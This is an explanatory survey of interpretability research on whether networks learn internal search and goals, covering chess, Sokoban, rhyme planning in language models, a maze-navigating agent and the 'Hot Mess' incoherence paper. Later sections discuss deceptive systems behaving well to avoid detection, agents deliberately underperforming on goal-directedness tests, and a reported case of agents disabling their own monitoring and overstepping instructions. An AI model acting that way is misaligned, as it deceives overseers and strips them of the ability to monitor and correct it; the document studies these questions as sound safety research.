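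They wanted positions that a player is unlikely to solve by pattern recognition. From 900,000 puzzles, they removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela couldn't, which left about 22,500, each with one winning line. If each player's turn counts as a move, Leela makes the first and third moves and its opponent makes the second.

The main technique was activation patching. The researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing its activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. If this made the correct first move much less likely, the original activations at that square had held information that Leela's choice depended on.

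The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most important of the other 61 squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. So Leela's choice of a move depends on information stored at the square where a piece might land a turn later.

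Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 connections between pairs of squares. Cutting the one between these two squares had a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together, and it reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of puzzles. A probe could also identify the third move's landing square from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

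Search requires comparing several lines of play, not just looking ahead along one, and Jenner and colleagues say that they didn't test for such comparison. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied puzzles with two promising lines and found that disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the probe for the seventh had low accuracy. The mechanism varied greatly with the type of puzzle. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent's reply was to capture the piece that had just moved, and in some other types no single head made much difference. Leela therefore probably considers alternatives, but nobody has shown how it scores them.

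Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the network's final choice was different, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The look-ahead still worked in these 8,648 puzzles. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting the same connection made the winning move less likely.

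The winning move was usually a sacrifice, and the network tended to replace it with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the preference for safety sometimes helps.

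Leela's network also has an output that estimates its chances of winning from a position. In 97% of the puzzles in which the network dropped the winning move, this output rated the position after that move above the position after the move it chose. So in thousands of puzzles the network didn't choose the move that led to the position it rated higher, although a researcher who had found both the look-ahead and this estimate might reasonably expect it to. The 2019 definition doesn't require the result of a search to determine what the system does.

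### A Sokoban player that benefits from waiting

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Researchers use a version in which each level has four boxes and a playable area of eight squares by eight. The agent gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 1 for each box it takes off a target and 0.1 at every step.

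In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a recurrent network for such games. It usually has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. The researchers built in neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure, and they used a model-free training method, but the network still rivalled agents with built-in planners.

The agent also behaved as if it were planning. It learned from relatively little data and handled different numbers of boxes. When researchers showed it the first position ten times before letting it move, its solve rate rose by 4.7%. A network that applied fixed rules to the current position could not have used the extra time. Later work found that the agent often pauses for a few steps on its own, and that its internal plan changes faster during those pauses.

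None of this proves that the network plans, since a slow set of heuristics might also need several ticks to settle. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They looked for evidence of all three in a DRC network they had trained.

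### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". They kept the probes simple, giving each only the 32 activations at a single square of one layer, so that it had little capacity to work out a plan by itself. These probes performed far better than probes given the board directly.

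Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers saw these paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, much like the bidirectional search algorithm. In some levels, a path first took an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the plan predicted its later behaviour better after each of the 15 additional ticks.

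To test whether the agent acted on the plan, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then used the probes to write "never" into the activations along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent takes the longer walk | Same, with random changes | Agent pushes the box the longer way | Same, with random changes |
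|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan also appeared at about the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra time. Across versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps, the better the probes could decode a plan, the more additional levels the network solved with extra time.

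The evidence for evaluation is the weakest of the three, because it rests mainly on examples of plans that improved. A planned path might change because the network evaluated it as bad, or because some rule changed it without any evaluation. Distinguishing these explanations required finding out how the network builds its paths.

### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did much of this for a separately trained DRC network and found they didn't need probes. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each is a grid of numbers laid over the board. In many of them, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will later move in one particular direction. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of its path and a "right" channel on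 the next two. Other channels do the same for the agent's own movements. In total, 59 of the 96 channels hold parts of the plan, and the researchers call these path channels.

When two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions, the network uses separate short-term and long-term channels. A long-term channel stores the later move until the agent has made the earlier one, and the later move then passes to a short-term channel.

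The network builds its plan with kernels, small patterns of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. One set responds to boxes, targets and the agent, and activates the path channels beside them. A second set extends the paths. If the "right" channel is active on one square, a kernel activates it on the next square to the right, and a mirror-image kernel extends paths backward from targets. The kernels that let a path turn a corner have smaller weights, so a path normally goes straight until something stops it.

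Walls put negative values into the path channels, which stop paths from running through the walls. The same kernels that extend a path also spread these negative values back along it, which erases a path that has reached a dead end. In one large level, a path growing backward from the target went straight on at a fork, turned at a wall and then ran into a second wall. The negative value there spread back and weakened the path. The other branch at the fork then became active and connected with the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and extended it straight through the wall.

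If a box has two workable routes, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the square where the routes divide. A slightly stronger direction soon suppresses the weaker one, so the researchers call the mechanism winner-takes-all. In a level with two equally good routes, one was suppressed within two steps. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

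### Tests of this explanation

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels carry the plan by erasing what the channels had stored from the previous step, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Because there are more path channels, they also repeated the test on a random 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

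They then edited channels according to what they believed each one meant, trying to make the agent take a chosen next move. They measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves and compared the results with those of probe-based edits.

| What the researchers edited | Moves changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
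| Box-movement and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, using a probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning because they come from channels just before the output, which would control the move in almost any network. The score for the box-movement channels is more informative because those channels hold the plan itself. The agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was.

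The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, and long paths tended to fade on larger ones. In another test, multiplying the weights of the extension kernels by 1.4 allowed it to solve a 40 by 40 level, which would be surprising if the explanation were badly wrong. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, had the same kinds of kernels and the same winner-takes-all mechanism.

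### The network and the 2019 definition

The Sokoban network clearly meets the definition's requirement that the search be internal. It does all its planning between receiving the picture of the board and choosing the next move, and it learned to plan during training, without a built-in tree like TreeQN's.

The network also does something that deserves to be called search, even though, like gradient descent, it doesn't list complete plans and compare them. Taufeeque and colleagues list four things a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of which states follow from which actions, a rule for deciding what to explore next, and a way to evaluate the results. The path channels and extension kernels supply at least part of the first two, since the kernels place the next activation on the square where a move would lead. The larger weights for going straight on act as a rule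 for what to explore first. The network keeps alternatives open, drops those that fail and settles on one of the rest.

It is more doubtful that the network has an explicit objective. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the activations in the path channels also work as scores. Targets contribute positive values and obstacles negative ones, these values spread along the paths, and the network selects the path with the higher value. If we identify an objective by how a system uses its numbers, as Hubinger did with the badly named variables in the maze program, these values are the best candidate for an explicit objective.

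However, the values in the path channels don't reflect path length, which matters a great deal to the base objective. An agent that finishes a level in 60 steps without taking a box off a target earns 14 − 6 = 8 points, while one that needs 100 steps earns 4. Although the values don't decrease as a path gets longer, the agent still prefers short paths, because paths grow by only a few squares per tick and a short one usually connects first. If each end grows by one square per tick, a route of 6 squares is complete after 3 ticks and a route of 10 after 5, by which time the shorter route has probably suppressed the longer one. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

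The preference for short paths comes from the timing of the search, so reading the scores would not reveal it. The winner-takes-all kernels are also biased towards some directions, and this bias can decide between equally good paths. We could describe the objective as "get the boxes to the targets" and treat the rest as quirks of the search, or we could say that the objective includes everything that affects the choice of path. The second description fits the behaviour better, but it means the objective is not explicitly represented in one place. The definition assumes that a system's objective can be distinguished from its search, but in this network the two partly overlap.

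### Does this settle whether mesa-optimizers exist?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and note that the regression networks didn't act as agents. They point to their network's planning process and to its learned value function, which differs harmlessly from the training reward.

There is a good case for this, because the network plans many moves ahead and carries out the plan, and researchers can find the plan, change it and explain how most of it arises. The missing step penalty adds little to that case. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that a mesa-objective could differ from the base objective, but the missing penalty is weak evidence of a different goal. The timing of the search makes up for it, so the agent ends up doing roughly what the reward favours. The kind of different goal that worried Hubinger and colleagues would lead the agent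 to pursue something else competently in a new situation, as with the red doors. This agent takes a longer route to the same target after someone tampers with its search, which is a much smaller departure.

The network seems to qualify as a mesa-optimizer if "explicitly represented" covers any internal score that guides the choice of plan. Someone who requires a separate objective that the search uses and that represents the system's preferences can reasonably say it isn't one. The experiments have made this disagreement much more precise, because both sides can now refer to the same kernels and channels.

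The other limitation is that Sokoban has fixed rules, a fully visible board and the same goal in every level. The network's structure also suits the task unusually well, because its grid of activations matches the grid of squares and it has several ticks in which to extend a path. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a Sokoban network of a more ordinary design, and in DRC agents playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. The Sokoban agent's plans contain only steps and pushes on a small board, so they cannot include gaining resources or avoiding being switched off.

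## 2023–2026: Applying the definitions to language models and agents

Unlike the Sokoban network, language models can write plans about almost anything, and developers have turned them into agents that run programs, browse the web and send messages. We have to decide which part of such an agent we are judging before we can apply the definitions to it.

### One run, written reasoning or the whole agent

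A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each run of the network, from its first layer to its last, produces one token, which is added to the text before the next run. Developers train many models with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer. An agent runs the model in a loop in which a program carries out the actions the model writes, such as running a command, and adds the results to the text. The agent may also keep notes in files and start more copies of the model to work on parts of the task.

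A language model can compare options in its written reasoning even if no single run of the network compares them. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest way to get a parcel to Leeds by Friday. The model writes that the post costs £6 but takes until Monday, a courier costs £15 and a motorcycle messenger costs £40. It then notes that the courier doesn't collect from the user's address, adds £4 for a taxi to the depot, and recommends the courier at £19. One run of the network might recall a price, another might add 15 and 4, and another might complete the phrase "so the cheapest is". The text as a whole contains a list of options, a score for each, a correction and a choice.

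The 2019 definition requires the search to happen inside the system, so whether a language model is an optimizer depends on what counts as the system. The network during a single forward pass may not be one, but the network together with its written reasoning is, and anyone can find its objective by reading that reasoning.

An agent might keep its objective in a file that it reads at the start of every session. Editing the file would make the agent pursue a different objective just as skilfully, so the agent is retargetable in Flint's sense without any change to its weights. A researcher who examined only the weights would find an ability to follow such files but not the objective. Ngo pointed out in 2020 that a group can have the six abilities on his list even if they are spread over its members. For example, if one copy of a model proposed plans, another predicted their consequences and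 a third carried out the best one, the group would choose plans by their outcomes even though no copy does so alone.

It seems best to draw the boundary of the system according to the question being asked. Someone who wants to predict what an agent will do tomorrow should examine the whole agent, including its files and copies, while someone who wants to know whether a goal would survive a fresh conversation with an empty file should examine the network.

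Written reasoning is also less reliable evidence than it looks. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates that the sum is near 92 while another works out that it ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the 1. That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand might also fail to determine the choice. We can test this by editing the reasoning. If somebody changes the courier's price in it to £50 and the model still recommends the courier, the written comparison didn't determine the recommendation.

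### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also looked for planning that never appears in the text. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written most of the line before choosing a rhyme, or it could have picked "rabbit" first and written a line that leads to it.

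To find out, the researchers built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Important ones were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

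Because the copy is imperfect, the researchers tested this explanation on the original network. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem, intervening at one position in the text at a time. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted "like", which sets up a comparison, and suppressing them produced wording that led to "habit" instead.

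In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In a poem about moonlight, the model changed the whole line to end with the new word, writing "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of "Illuminating the peaceful night".

This is good evidence of a representation that works like a goal, because it is in place before the action, it shapes the steps towards the result, and changing it changes how the line ends. There is less evidence of search. Two candidate words were active at once, but nobody showed that the network predicted how a line ending in each would turn out and compared the results. The goal is also very small, since it concerns a word fewer than ten words away.

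The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their features may have missed planned words in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They also say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the published cases are ones where the method worked.

### How general is this planning?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rhyme result into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it both to produce that word more than one token later (forward planning) and to write a context that makes the word fit (backward planning). A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin before it writes "is", but it would have written "is" anyway, so this isn't backward planning.

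Their simplest test is to have a model continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, although "a" is much more common. In the Qwen-3 family of open models, the two smallest always wrote "a". The largest they analysed internally, with 14 billion parameters (weights), wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off its features for the planned word lowered its accuracy on these cases. Amplifying the same kind of features fivefold in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters corrected many of their mistakes, so those models seem to have a rudimentary form of the mechanism.

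In couplets, by contrast, the Qwen-3 models typically wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, they retrieved the sound they needed to match from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% accuracy for ordinary rhymes. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did, so the models showed forward planning but little backward planning.

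Two other studies examined which position in the text determines a model's rhyme. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, developed simpler tests of planning that don't need millions of features. Ma and Rui (2026) report in *Where's the Plan?* that this work found that most open models up to 30 billion parameters rely on the last word of the first line, not the line break. Ma and Rui compared what a probe can read at the line break with what the model uses. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a probe could predict the coming rhyme word from the line break much better than from the positions after it.

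They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this moved the second line to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In every other model, including a Llama with 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models kept using the rhyming word itself rather than the information at the line break, even though that information was readable.

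Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried Anthropic's experiment on four much smaller open models. Adding a word's features at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin had selected features by the words they promote, which could miss a plan stored in another form, so he also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin concludes that the results limit where the original finding applies but do not refute it.

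Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model that plans at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan case by case, wherever planning reduces their training loss enough to be worthwhile. If so, we shouldn't expect a single yes or no answer to whether a model plans, and knowing that it plans a rhyme, we can infer little about whether it plans a purchase.

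### A language model in a maze

An agent that chooses actions offers a more direct test. In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes without loops. They told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step, it received the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, reasoned briefly, and then chose up, down, left or right.

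The researchers compared each of the agent's moves with the best available ones. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 67% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The agent therefore seemed to respond to the layout of the task rather than to incidental features such as whether the goal was on the left.

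Three further tasks involved keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in identical grids without a key.

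Barnett's agent collected keys it couldn't use because it had learned to do so from its rewards in a similar game. GPT-OSS-20B's instructions gave it no reason to pursue a key for its own sake. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned to associate keys with progress from its training text. The instructions may also have contributed, because the prompt for these tasks explained how keys work and stressed that the agent must pick one up before opening a door. An outside observer could easily mistake the resulting behavior for a weak second goal.

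### Reading a map from the activations

A wrong move might mean the agent wasn't pursuing the goal, or that it was wrong about where the goal was. To distinguish these, Arghal and colleagues tried to read the agent's picture of the maze from its activations. They trained a probe that took the activations from just before the model began reasoning, along with the coordinates of one square, and predicted what was on that square. Running the probe on every square produced a map.

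The maps were right about roughly 70% of squares. They usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions but showed walls poorly. They were decoded with a small neural network probe, which got 76% on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39% for a simpler linear probe. The neural network may therefore have computed part of the map itself, which is less of a concern for the very simple probes that sufficed in Sokoban.

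Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. If the goal is straight above the agent but the map puts it above and to the right, for example, moving right is a mistake in the real maze but a good move on the map. Of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze, 57.9% on average were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial fraction of the failures.

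That may be right, but coincidence could account for part of the 57.9%. If one or two of the four moves are optimal, a random move will be optimal between a quarter and half of the time. In the reverse case, between 61% and 87% of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map were optimal in the real maze, depending on grid size. Overall, the real maze accounted for about 87% of the agent's moves, compared with 82.5% for the decoded map. We would expect the opposite if the map accurately recorded what the agent believed.

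Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the agent's plan. A second probe predicted the next ten moves together, so that it couldn't build a plausible route by continuing from its own earlier guesses. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it. Longer sequences showed the opposite pattern, with the first five moves exactly right in 7.3% of cases before the reasoning and fewer after it. The decoded maps also became less accurate after the reasoning, falling from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the network represents from the broad layout of the maze towards the next move.

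The probe's 7.3% accuracy in predicting five moves is far above the roughly 0.1% expected from random guessing. But many routes include long straight stretches, so a probe that had learned only the agent's heading would often predict several moves in a row. The result is better evidence that the activations contain a direction of travel than that they contain a detailed route.

### Information that is present but may not be used

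None of these probes shows that the agent acts on the map or the plan. The maze is written out in the prompt, so some trace of it is bound to reach the later activations even if nothing there depends on it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its future outputs perfectly, but the model isn't planning. Similarly, Ma and Rui could read out rhymes that most models did not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, also urges caution about what we conclude from the presence of information.

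Arghal and colleagues therefore intervened on the network by copying activations from one maze to another. The two mazes in each pair differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. Replacing the activations in a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers at once always did, but this is close to replacing the input, because every layer's activations for the maze's squares then come from the other maze.

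The intervention may have failed because the information is spread over many layers and the unchanged ones outweighed the changed one, so the failure doesn't prove that the agent ignores its map. Still, the evidence is weaker than in the Sokoban experiments, in which researchers rewrote the plan and the agent followed the new one. We know that GPT-OSS-20B's activations contain a rough map, but not whether the map guides its moves.

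### Splitting errors into consistent and random parts

Even a complete account of one run wouldn't tell us whether the agent would pursue the same thing in the next. The usual story about a misaligned optimizer assumes that it would. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this assumption by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

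error = bias² + variance;

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error,

with both totals taken over all the questions. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10 and we measure error by the squared distance from it.

| Answers given | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 or 12, equally often | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
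| 10 or 14, equally often | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 9.9 or 10.1, equally often | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The researchers adapted this measure to multiple-choice questions and software repairs, and generally collected at least 30 answers per task. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that was random. This also held when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups of attempts were about equally accurate. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

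Model size had a less consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the random share stayed the same or rose. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent can't do this with an action it has already taken, such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues studied learned optimizers directly by training transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple optimizer they had written. The optimizer moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. Each transformer learned to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position, then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps. Larger transformers finished closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank much faster with size than variance did. The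 researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

They describe this as something like training a mesa-optimizer, but it is an unusual example because the transformers learned to copy an optimizer's steps. A network can do that with a rule that maps each position to a movement, without representing the function or comparing points on it. In Demski's terms, the transformers could be controllers that perform no selection. The variance also has a different source from that in the other experiments. The transformers always produced their most likely output, so the variance came from different starting points rather than repeated attempts at the same problem.

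Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will tend to look like industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that a badly specified training objective could still produce consistent errors, and recommend more work on that problem.

### What the critics said

The blogger RobertM objected to the measure itself in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). Error-incoherence is a share of the error, so it can be close to 1 in a system that hardly ever errs, as in the last row of the table. Such a system could pursue a goal extremely well, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought that the results on model size were mixed at best, and that the small transformers in the optimizer experiment missed the lowest point because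 they couldn't reach it, not because they had another aim.

In the discussion of that post, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another apologised for the accompanying blog post, which they had written more hastily than the paper, but defended the results. He argued that developers work hard to reduce errors, but hardly at all on whether the remaining errors are consistent or random. If those errors are mostly random, any unintended goal is less likely to be the same across copies of a model or from one day to the next.

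This reply has some merit, since many copies of an agent would find it harder to work towards a shared unwanted goal if each had a different goal. But the measure compares separate attempts, whereas Ngo's coherence concerns whether a whole system works to carry out one plan. An agent might choose a different goal in each of 30 runs and pursue it single-mindedly every time. Its error-incoherence would be high, but any one run could still do a great deal of harm.

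RobertM also complained that the paper assumes away deceptive systems. The researcher answered that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the system acts on its goal, but while it is behaving well to avoid detection, it makes no errors to divide into bias and variance.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an alternative explanation for the finding that answers vary more when reasoning is longer. Some questions may allow a short argument for only one answer but long arguments for several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. The correlation would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence about the models.

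For a structural definition, the most useful criticism is that random errors can have different causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes an agent that reads a warning early on and loses track of it, an agent that never looks for the warning, and an agent that takes the warning into account and goes ahead anyway. Repeating the warning just before the decision should help the first agent, and an easy way to ask for more information should help the second. Only failures that persist after both changes would point to the agent's values. The post predicts that few would persist, but the prediction had not been tested.

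### Separating ability from willingness

RobertM's point about the small transformers applies to most behavioural measures, including MacDermott and colleagues' (2024) test of how well a goal predicts a system's decisions. An agent that tries hard but plans badly would score low, and so would one that doesn't try.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how far a model uses the abilities it has for a given task, as Arghal and colleagues explain. In a simplified example, a task requires finding a faulty file and then repairing it. Tested on each part separately, one agent finds the file 90% of the time and repairs it 80% of the time. If it uses both abilities fully and the two parts are independent, it should complete the whole task 72% of the time. A second agent that does each part perfectly should complete the whole task every time. If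 both agents complete it 72% of the time, only the first has fully used its abilities.

Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in this sense differs from performance in language models and carries over from one task to another. The measure is a clear improvement for agents that don't hide their abilities, but an agent that deliberately did badly on the separate parts as well as the whole task would just look incapable. The measure also concerns a goal the experimenter assigned. A model could score highly because it will work hard at anything a user asks, without having any lasting goal of its own, or because doing well on assigned tasks serves such a goal.

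### Over-persistence or something else

In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI could not say whether its agents had overstepped their instructions merely because they were too persistent or for some other reason (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

An agent that gets around a restriction could issue the same commands in the same order for any of three reasons. It may be over-persistent, meaning that it is trying to finish its assigned task and treats the restriction as one more obstacle. It may have misread its instructions and believe the action is allowed, like the maze agent that may have had the wrong map. Or it may represent escaping restrictions as worth doing, either for its own sake or for some other goal unrelated to the task.

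These explanations for overstepping predict different responses to changes in the agent's situation. An over-persistent agent should stop overstepping if it learns that the task is already finished or is offered a permitted route that is just as quick. An agent that misread its instructions should stop when someone corrects the misunderstanding. An agent with a separate goal might continue overstepping in unrelated tasks, and might give something up to do so. Researchers can make these comparisons without examining the agent's internals, but an agent that recognised the test could behave as an over-persistent one would.

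A structural test would therefore have to find what the agent represented about the restriction and the task before it acted, and then change that representation. If weakening the representation of the unfinished task stopped the overstepping and left the agent's other abilities intact, that would support over-persistence as the explanation. If the overstepping continued until researchers altered a representation that also guided the agent's choices in unrelated tasks, a separate goal would be more likely. The test would have to cover the agent's notes and any messages between its copies, since the goal might be stored there rather than in the network. Finding that the agent represented the restriction when it acted wouldn't be enough, because any agent that has read its instructions will do that.
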